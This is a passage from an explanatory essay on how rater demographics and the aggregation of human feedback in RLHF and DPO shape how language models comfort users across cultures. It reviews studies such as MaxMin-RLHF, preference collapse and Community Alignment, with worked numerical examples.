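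Pretraining also teaches some cultures' norms better than others. Dolan (2026) describes research in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. A model that misjudges a population's moral concerns may well misjudge its emotional values too, though the two are different.

### Imagination and reasoning in place of missing raters

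Raters can reward a reply they would not want themselves. A cheerful rater in Texas might recognise that a bereaved stranger wants quiet sympathy, and a developer could instruct all its raters to think about people unlike themselves. Even a pool of raters from one country will contain people with very different emotional values.

González Barman and his co-authors accept that a homogeneous group can consider other perspectives, but argue that its members' experiences limit what they can conceive. People often notice a blind spot only when someone with a different perspective points it out. They cite primatology, where researchers emphasised males' role in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and drew attention to the active role of females. Similarly, a rater who has never seen encouragement give offence may not think to give an encouraging response a lower rating.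 This is a good reason to expect worse judgments from a homogeneous group of raters, but it doesn't show that every judgment will be wrong.

Developers can also write the missing perspectives into a model's principles. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained with human feedback mainly from North Americans and with written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers said it was unclear in advance how this combination would influence the model. A principle can encourage a model to consider other cultures without specifying what people in those cultures like to hear when they are sad.

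A model might be able to work this out by reasoning carefully, but training it to do so can still require human judgments. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested several ways of using step-by-step reasoning to make a model adopt a given perspective. The best was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check automatically, which requires someone to supply the correct answers. In OpinionQA, one of the two datasets used, those answers come from public opinion surveys.

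Reasoning may also introduce biases. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), reasoning models often converge on repetitive strategies. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers tended to vary more when models reasoned in languages further from English. This suggests that a model's reasoning depends partly on the language it uses, though more varied answers are not necessarily more faithful to any culture. Reasoning can help a model apply what it knows about a population, but it is much less likely to reveal a preference that nobody has recorded.

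### Asking the user

The premise that nothing later restores the missing values is the easiest to challenge. A model can ask whether the user wants advice or just wants to talk. It can also draw on earlier conversations, or on what the user has written about a funeral or a family. If it does this well, its raters' views about comfort may matter very little.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale provide some support for this argument. They analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when the PRISM survey asked them to instruct an AI in their own words. Most of the values they coded were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents, and respondents disagreed about how humanlike an AI should be. Many wanted an AI to do some things by default and others only when asked, so a model that responds well to requests could satisfy people with conflicting preferences.

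But many users will not say what comfort they want, and some could not describe it. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* points out that culture influences how people express distress, so a model may not recognise it and so may not ask. If raters prefer immediate consolation to a question, tuning on their feedback will also make the model ask less often. Asking will sometimes work, which is enough to defeat the strong version of the argument, but the weak version remains plausible.

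### Three predictions

If missing feedback causes emotional misfit, three things should follow:

1. Changing the raters should move a model towards the new raters' emotional values.
2. Misfit should be larger for populations that the rater pool leaves out.
3. Adding feedback from those populations should reduce their misfit.

A fair test of the first prediction would keep the starting model, prompts, candidate replies and instructions the same and change only the raters. Even then, a difference between two rater pools could reflect their working conditions as well as their cultures. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress during rating could change what raters prefer, though they have not yet tested this. If it pushed most raters in the same direction, collecting more ratings would not average the effect away.

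The second prediction is easier to check, but confirming it would be weaker evidence about the cause. Pretraining text is mostly in English and from Western sources, so it could produce the same pattern even if raters had no influence. There is also some evidence against the prediction, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues found clear misfits even for European Americans, whom training data represents well.

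The third prediction, suggested by *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), is that feedback from diverse cultures could make models culturally aware and useful beyond the setting in which they were developed. To test this, researchers need to measure the results in each population separately. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reversed these figures would still correctly predict that 50% of people overall prefer A, but would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

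If misfit did not fall, the new ratings might have made no difference, or the developer might have pooled them with many more old ones. If it did fall, the extra data might have helped regardless of who supplied it, since Christian and colleagues found that more preference data weakened leanings from pretraining. A good experiment would therefore also train a model on as much extra feedback from the original raters.

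## Why diverse raters can still produce one emotional style

Recruiting raters from more populations may change a model very little if the developer pools all their choices into one reward model. Raters can also choose only among the replies they see. If all the replies offer the same kind of consolation, a rater who wants another kind cannot record that preference.

### The comforting style that models share

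Assistants from different developers already comfort people in similar ways. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan et al., 2026) divides comforting language into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, paraphrasing, giving advice and asking questions. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, along with people who had a background in psychology, replied to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. The models typically restated what the person had written and told them that their feelings made sense, then offered advice or information mixed with more reassurance. A template with this order of tactics fitted 83% to 90% of each model's replies but 40% of the human ones.

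Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they tested it again on newer models answering 1,000 posts. The template fitted 60% to 83% of the model replies and 6% of the human ones. The human figure is low partly because the human replies this time were popular Reddit comments, 68% of which described the commenter's own experiences, which the models in the first study never did. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, similarly found that models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, while people used a more even mix of strategies.

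In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. But these averages could hide a group of readers who would have preferred a question or a shared experience. Depending on the model, only 1% to 11% of replies asked about the person's feelings or situation.

Models may share this style because they learned from similar text, rather than because developers pooled ratings or gave raters a narrow range of replies to choose from. But if most raters like a style, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings will reinforce it.

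### When two groups share one reward model

Consider an invented example in which a bereaved user can get either a secular reply, about how grief eases with time, or a spiritual reply, about the comfort of faith. Group A supplies 80% of the raters and picks the secular reply 90% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and picks it 10% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the secular reply is

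0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits this share is

ln(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05

in favour of the secular reply, where ln is the natural logarithm. Group A's choices alone would have given a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the secular reply, and group B's the same gap in favour of the spiritual one. The pooled gap is therefore 1.15 away from group A's and about 3.2 away from group B's.

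Tuning then multiplies the model's starting odds by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty weight. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the odds that the tuned model writes the secular reply are about 35,000 to 1. Users in group A get the reply they prefer 90% of the time, and users in group B get theirs 10% of the time.

The developer in this example counted every choice group B's members made, yet leaving them out would have made almost no difference to users. With group A's choices alone, the odds in favour of the secular reply would have been about 3.5 billion to 1, and both groups would still have received it practically every time. Even if group B supplied 40% of the raters, the tuned model would favour the secular reply by about 25 to 1. Recruiting more raters from group B has a large effect on the replies only when the two groups of raters are close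 to equal in size.

### Other ways to combine the groups' choices

A developer could give the two groups equal weight regardless of their size, which would remove the majority's advantage in the feedback but would not correct a bias the model already had. The pooled share is then 50% and the reward gap is zero, so tuning doesn't change how often the model writes each reply. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, each group gets its choice half the time. If it wrote the secular reply 90% of the time, perhaps because of its pretraining text, it continues to do so, and group B gets its choice only 18% of the time.

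Another option is to maximise the chance that users in the worse-off group get the reply they prefer. If the model writes the secular reply with probability p, this chance is 0.1 + 0.8p for users in group A and 0.9 − 0.8p for users in group B. The smaller of the two is largest when p is 0.5, which makes both 50%. This is fair to the groups, but the share of all users who get the reply they prefer falls from 74% to 50%.

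If the model is given each user's group, it can show group A the secular reply and group B the spiritual one. In each group, 90% of members then get the reply they prefer. The other 10% get the reply most of their group prefers, so a religious member of group A gets one that doesn't mention faith. Among 1,000 users, 100 get the wrong reply, compared with 260 under pooling.

The table compares these options and a model that writes each reply as often as raters chose it. The last three columns each give the chance that a user receives the reply they prefer.

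| How the developer combines choices | Secular replies | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, β = 0.1, even start | Nearly 100% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Replies in proportion to raters' choices | 74% | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Equal group weights, even start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal group weights, start 90% secular | 90% | 82% | 18% | 69% |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
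| Separate reward for each group | Nearly all for A, nearly none for B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the example, the model must choose between two incompatible replies. A real model could mention faith briefly or ask whether faith matters to the user, and either might please both groups.

### The limits of a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of the problem. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward the group would get from a model tuned for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the model tuned on pooled choices. Both rewards include the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They derive a minimum size for this gap, and this minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. It also rises as the penalty weakens, because the model can then move further in the majority's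 direction.

The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that rewards are a linear function of bounded features of the prompt and reply. It also requires the group to differ from another group more than any of the remaining groups do. The researchers call this an impossibility result. It rules out serving every such group ideally with a single reward, but a single model can still adapt its replies to different users.

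An alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the groups stop changing, so the developer does not need to know anyone's religion or nationality. During tuning, the method finds the group that currently gets the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

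In a small experiment with GPT-2, simulated raters judged continuations of film reviews. Of these raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work in cases like the secular and spiritual replies, where pleasing one group more means pleasing the other less.

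A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, slightly worse than guessing, and when it was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%. Accuracy for the first group stayed at about 72%. A group can therefore supply a third of the feedback and still have almost no influence on the reward model.

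The benefit of MaxMin-RLHF is less certain. On one dataset, the tuned model beat the untuned one in 57.5% of comparisons judged from the first group's point of view and 60% from the second's. A single reward trained equally on both groups achieved 56% and 52%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, and they used only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

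### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would not solve the problem. Suppose 74% of raters prefer the secular reply and the reward model reflects this exactly. The tuned model writes the two replies in the same proportions only if β is 1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either. If β is 1 but the starting model wrote the spiritual reply 99% of the time, the tuned model still writes it about 97% of the time.

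A low β creates a separate distortion. Xiao and colleagues calculate that when β is 0.1 and the reward model puts the majority's preference above 70%, the tuned model writes the majority's reply more than 99% of the time. They call it "preference collapse" in extreme cases, when the model practically ignores a minority's preference. The 35,000 to 1 odds in the bereavement example are one such case.

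These calculations describe the ideal endpoint of tuning, and real training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but cannot remove it. They add that reward models often overfit their training data, in which case β may partly correct the size of the reward gaps. The odds in practice could therefore be far less extreme than 35,000 to 1.

The researchers also tested whether starting models lean strongly towards one reply. They generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models from Meta, and found that one reply in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other. They suspect that length explains much of this, because every extra word makes a reply less probable. The finding is therefore weak evidence about emotional style. A model may assign one exact wording a far lower probability than another and still produce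 spiritual and secular replies equally often, because each kind of reply can be worded in many ways.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal model produces replies in the proportions implied by the reward model. The simplest version made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, so they applied the new term only to replies to which the starting model already gave a reasonably high probability. This reduced a measure of the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

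Matching the raters' proportions may not be better for users. In the bereavement example, it raises group B's chance of getting the reply it prefers from 10% to 31%, but lowers group A's from 90% to 69%, because the model has no information about which group a user belongs to. Varied replies are more useful when users can see several or ask for another.

### How much each group cares

Counting choices also ignores how much each reply matters to people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this using utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much a person values a reply. The paper defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in some population, users get half the value they could have had.

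The analysis gives every person their own Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance of choosing a reply depends on the difference in utility multiplied by a number k. A higher k means that people choose the reply they value more with greater consistency. The researchers write this number as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

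(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible replies. This limit is about 1.1 when k is 1 and 2.5 when k is 5. It holds even with unlimited comparisons.

Changing the bereavement example shows why. Suppose k is 5 and 20% of users value the spiritual reply at 1 and the secular one at 0. The other 80% value the secular reply at 0.1 and the spiritual one at 0. The minority almost always picks the spiritual reply, and the majority picks the secular one about 62% of the time, so overall the two replies tie almost exactly. But the spiritual reply has an average utility of 0.2, which is 2.5 times the secular reply's 0.08. If there were many mildly pleasant secular replies, each tied with the spiritual one, a developer who saw only the choices would have little chance of finding the one reply that some users value highly.

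The loss arises because someone who strongly prefers a reply can pick it at most 100% of the time, so many people with a slight preference for a different reply can cancel out the choices of a few with a strong preference. This matters for replies to grief, because some users may find a reply merely adequate while others find it deeply comforting. The proof does not establish how common such cases are.

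RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse than this limit. If the tuned model can move freely from the starting model, their distortion is at least about k when k is large, roughly double the limit. If the penalty keeps the tuned model close to the starting model, their distortion can grow exponentially with k. This can happen because the reward model best fits the pairs of replies that raters compared most often, while the penalty may restrict the tuned model to two replies that raters rarely compared with each other.

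Nash learning from human feedback aims for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves the lowest possible distortion in every setting that Gölz and colleagues consider, but this guarantee covers average utility, not the utility of each group. In the original bereavement example, the secular reply wins 74% of comparisons, so Nash learning would also give it to everyone if the penalty were weak enough.

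*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups by letting the model adapt to information about the user. The method trains one model that achieves the same limit for every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap, as when a user is French, elderly and Catholic. One comparison per rater is still enough. The number of raters needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it roughly doubles when the smallest group's share of the population halves.

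The researchers tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, which they converted into one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more value.

Two of their other results show when group labels help. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, distortion for that group can approach 1, which is ideal. If the labels are unrelated to preferences, the method can do no better than the original limit. Brodkey and colleagues also assume the model has users' group labels during both training and use. Nationality might predict preferences about comfort quite poorly, given how much ideal affect varies within countries, and many users never tell an assistant their religion.

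### When every candidate reply is alike

The bereavement example assumed that the starting model was equally likely to write either reply. Suppose instead that it writes a spiritual reply only once in 50 attempts, and that raters compare two independently generated replies. In about 39 of every 1,000 comparisons, raters will choose between a secular reply and a spiritual one. If group B makes a fifth of all comparisons, its members will make about eight of those 39. In the other 961, both replies are of the same kind, so raters can express only their views about length, wording or tone.

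Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They use a similar example, in which someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and some users would prefer a reply that affirms their faith while others would prefer a secular one. The example is an illustration rather than a result. The study measured broad cultural values.

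The researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

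The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The prompts fell into ten categories, including personal advice and support ("Help me talk to my mom"). For each prompt, participants chose among four replies in their own language. Three were hand-picked to represent the two ends of one of two value dimensions and a balanced position between them, and the fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scored each person on both dimensions by averaging the positions of the replies they chose.

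They then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify where the open-ended replies fell. GPT-4o classified 80% to 91% of the hand-selected replies correctly, depending on language and dimension. People within each country varied widely, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. When the models replied in English, almost all of their scores fell there.

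The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. Someone just below either minimum counts as unrepresented, even if they would be happy with the models' replies. The calculation also leaves out every choice of the default Llama reply, because including that reply would have given most prompts an extra secular-rational or self-expression option. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The 41% figure therefore shows that models cover a narrow range of values, but not that 59% of people dislike their replies.

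The results also fit poorly with the idea that each country has its own preferences. On these everyday prompts, the value dimensions explained differences among people within countries, but not differences between countries. Models' replies did vary with language. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. A group that gets poor candidate replies may therefore be religious people in all five countries rather than the population of any one country.

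### Asking for varied replies

Developers usually generate candidate replies independently, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four such replies included at least one expressing a given value. On average across models, only 15% of sets included a reply expressing traditional values, and only 30% included one expressing survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, since a model can vary its words without changing the values it expresses.

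To solve this, they had one model write all four replies together and told it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. The models could already write such replies but rarely did by default.

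To see whether this affects training, the researchers took about 5,500 prompts from the PRISM dataset and created three sets of candidate replies. The first contained independent replies from Llama 3.3 70B, the second PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third Llama replies written together to be diverse. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always favoured one value. The rater was the same for all three sets, so the experiment isolated the effect of the candidate replies.

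The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training on the chosen replies, followed by DPO. Each figure is how often the judge found that the tuned model expressed the target value better than the original model, so 50% means no change.

| Value the simulated rater favoured | Independent replies, one model | Independent replies, 21 models | Varied replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
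| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

When the replies came independently from one model, a rater completely committed to traditional values did not measurably shift the model toward those values. Drawing replies from 21 models helped a little, but far less than asking a single model for varied replies. The pattern was similar for other training methods and for a larger Llama model. The main exception came when the researchers simply showed the 8B model ten examples of preferred replies. For survival values, varied examples from a single model then produced a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for examples from the 21 models.

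This is strong evidence that a narrow range of candidate replies can make raters' values almost irrelevant, since no mixture of human raters would be as consistent as the simulated one. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results. The tuned models may therefore have learned some of its quirks along with the target values. On hand-labelled pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers about 86% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values and 78% for survival and self-expression.

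Researchers disagree about how uniform models are. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The original paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. Some excess similarity remained under Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more diverse, which supports Zhang and colleagues' approach. Their criticism applies less to the Meta study because that study compared models' replies with people's preferences on the same prompts.

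### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, with about two thirds of the comparisons in languages other than English. Raters chose among three varied replies and one default reply in the first turn of each conversation, and among four varied replies in later turns. Zhang and colleagues told them to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, whereas OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its researchers.

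The dataset also makes it easier to avoid pooling. It records which rater made each choice, and the median rater made 67 choices, so researchers can look for groups of raters or model individuals. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also check whether a split reflects real disagreement or one person's whim. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

It covers emotion less thoroughly. The researchers told Llama to avoid mental and emotional health when generating starting prompts, though the prompts did include life advice and well-being. Raters also wrote their own prompts about things that mattered to them, such as religion, family or relationships, so some conversations probably concern grief or loneliness. All raters needed some English, which excludes many people in Brazil and India whose emotional values may differ most from those of earlier rater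 pools.

Asking a model for replies that express diverse values may not produce diverse ways of comforting someone. Four replies to a bereaved user could express different views about religion and still all validate the user's feelings, offer advice and end with encouragement. To learn whether some users prefer restraint, a developer would probably need to ask for replies that differ in warmth, length or willingness to give advice.

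Showing raters more varied candidate replies can also make the effect of pooling worse. If raters rarely see a spiritual reply, the reward model learns little about it, and the tuned model may still write one occasionally. If raters regularly compare spiritual and secular replies, the reward model can learn that 74% of them prefer the secular one, and tuning with a weak penalty will then almost eliminate spiritual replies. A developer who broadens the candidate replies therefore also needs a way to keep the groups' choices separate.

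## What changes in a model when its raters change

If feedback shapes how a model responds to feelings, changing only the raters should change its responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). Their participants' ratings included how well each reply took account of the user's emotions.

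### One pool of replies and several groups of raters

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Of these, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. The prompts all concerned gender and came from collections that developers use to test models for safety and bias. In one prompt, the user asks why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A small model without safety training wrote the replies, sometimes after being told to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

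Each participant rated five replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. The instructions defined emotional awareness as the ability to identify the user's emotions correctly and consider them, which is closer to emotion recognition than to emotional values. Many of the prompts were hostile rather than sad, so the study is only indirect evidence about comfort.

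Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each demographic trait while holding the others constant. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating a reply higher for emotional awareness. Conservatives had 27.1% higher odds than liberals, according to the detailed results; the abstract gives 27.9%, which the detailed results report for sensitivity. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating.

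These percentages compare odds, so the differences in the share of participants are smaller than they sound. If half of White participants called a given reply emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 59% of Black participants did. If half of liberals did, the figure for conservatives would be 56%.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Participants gave differing ratings to about 85% of the replies. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

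### What tuning on each group changed

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from one group at a time. They gave each side of a comparison the same number of ratings, so a larger group had no advantage. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave each of the tuned models' replies a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

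The table sets the groups' ratings beside the average results for the seven models.

| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds of a higher rating from the first group | Score of models tuned on the first group's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 0.046 lower |
| Conservative and liberal raters | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 0.049 lower |
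| Male and female raters | Toxicity | 18% lower | 0.035 higher |

All three differences between the tuned models were statistically significant. A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means GPT-4o-mini classified about five more replies in every hundred as emotionally aware. This is small in absolute terms, but tuning on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 compared with the untuned models, so the choice of raters made a difference more than half as large as the benefit of tuning. The choice between male and female raters mattered much less for toxicity, where tuning on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242.

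The effects were also specific to the trait being rated. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those tuned on men's, and the groups whose emotional-awareness ratings produced different models did not produce differences in toxicity. This is evidence against one group's feedback being better in every respect.

The comparison between Black and White raters uses little data, because the study had only 138 Black participants, who could have given at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The two groups may also have differed in nationality. At least 178 of the 748 White participants must have lived in Germany, since only 570 participants in the whole study lived elsewhere or withheld their country. Nationality had no significant effect on the ratings, so it probably does not explain the result, but the comparison does not completely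 isolate ethnicity.

### Higher ratings but lower-scoring models

Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the replies, yet models tuned on their feedback scored lower on it. Similarly, men found the replies less toxic, but models tuned on their feedback scored as more toxic. In every comparison, GPT-4o-mini gave the less favourable score to the model tuned on feedback from the group that had rated the original replies more favourably.

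Lenient scoring could explain this, although Ali and colleagues did not test it. With DPO, a model learns from differences between better-rated and worse-rated replies. Suppose a strict rater gives a thoughtful reply 4 out of 5 for emotional awareness and a perfunctory one 2, while a lenient rater gives both 4. The model can learn to prefer the thoughtful reply from the strict rater's scores but not from the lenient rater's. Leniency would have this effect only if it blurred distinctions between replies, because a rater who added one point to every score would still rank them in the same order.

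Some of the leniency might come from how raters habitually use rating scales rather than from their views about emotions. Tsai and colleagues corrected for such habits when they compared ideal affect between populations. A developer who assumes that the same rating means the same thing from two groups could mistake a difference in scale use for a difference in values.

The groups may instead have had different ideas of what emotional awareness looks like. A rater might find a blunt reply caring because it takes the user's side, while GPT-4o-mini might give higher scores to replies that name and validate a feeling. A model tuned on that rater's feedback would then score lower with GPT-4o-mini even if it suited the rater better. Two human experts who checked 50 replies agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time, but this shows only that the scores matched the experts' standard,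 not that they matched each rater group's.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each group unlabeled replies from both tuned models. If Black raters preferred the model tuned on Black raters' feedback, its low score would reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard. If both groups preferred the other model, leniency would be the more likely explanation. Ali and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini to score the tuned models, so their experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, but not that each group is better served by its own feedback.

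### Whether a group's own judgments predict it best

In a content moderation experiment reported in *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. The workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. At least ten workers rated each of the 1,500 pairs, which the researchers had chosen because earlier raters disagreed on them.

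Raters' own opinions varied with age, politics and education. Raters whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting unequal treatment than those with a bachelor's degree, and those who had not finished high school had 44% lower odds. Political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats. Raters aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds than younger ones, although the paper's discussion of this figure gives the opposite direction. Gender, race and LGBTQ identity made no significant difference to these opinions.

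The researchers then trained small language models, called classifiers, to predict the labels of different groups. The classifier trained on a group's own labels was often not the best at predicting them. Classifiers trained on White raters' labels predicted non-White raters' labels with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for those trained on non-White raters' own labels. Guessing would give 50%, because the measure weights both possible answers equally. Classifiers trained on men's labels also predicted women's labels slightly better than those trained on women's own, and vice versa, but both gender gaps were within the margin of error.

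Training on a group's own labels produced the best results for White raters and, by half a point, for raters under 38. But for Democrats, independents and Republicans, the classifier trained on everybody's labels did best. It had more data than the others, which may have mattered more than how closely its raters matched the people whose labels it had to predict. A small population could therefore get a less accurate reward model from its own feedback alone than from its own feedback combined with other people's.

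These results are weak evidence about personal values because the classifiers were trained and tested on raters' guesses about what the average American would say. People from different groups may make similar guesses even if their own opinions differ. In some cases the classifiers also did barely better than chance, so they may not have learned either group's views well.

### Keeping disagreement in the feedback

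Lerner and colleagues also had the group-specific classifiers vote on each pair, with equal weight for each group's classifier regardless of how many labels the group had supplied. Compared with a single classifier trained on all labels, this improved predictions significantly for eight of the nine broad demographic groups and for nine of 24 narrower ones, such as White Democratic women aged 38 or over. The narrower groups that improved included the largest in the dataset as well as some of the smallest, so better representation of minorities cannot fully explain the gain. Part of it may arise because several classifiers voting together tend to make fewer errors than one.

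Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement within a single set of ratings. They tuned models on all the individual ratings, on the average rating of each reply, on the majority's rating, on one rater's rating, or only on replies that everyone had rated identically. GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the average reductions were as follows.

| Ratings used for tuning | Reduction in toxicity |
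|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating of each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. Some of this advantage could come from having more training examples, since each reply had about three raters and so gave about three examples instead of one. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one rating per reply, as a majority vote does. If two people rate a reply as harmless and a third finds it highly toxic, the average moves towards the third person's rating, while a majority vote discards it.

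The researchers ran this comparison only for toxicity, so it does not show whether keeping every rating makes a model more emotionally aware. It also does not show that the raters who disagreed with the majority were better served. A single toxicity score may reward caution, and raters who flag toxicity that others miss push a model toward caution. When rating replies to grief, a dissenting rater may want a different kind of comfort rather than a safer reply. Averaging would then blend incompatible wishes, as pooling did in the example of secular and spiritual replies.

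### How model rankings shift between regions

Researchers can also study the effect of raters without tuning a model, by letting different people choose among finished ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for example, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries and links their ratings to their demographics. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote an opening message, rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (recorded as 1 to 100), and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

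The researchers ranked the models by how often each one beat the others, counting a win over a strong model for more than a win over a weak one. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but sixth among participants in the United States. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 came seventh overall but fourteenth among participants in Asia, while Mistral 7B came fourteenth overall but seventh among those in Africa. A developer who recruited raters in only one of these regions could easily have picked a different model.

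Some of this movement is probably due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. The American and British samples had at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for all the other regions. The regional results therefore support the claim that rankings are unstable more strongly than the claim that Africans in general like Mistral 7B.

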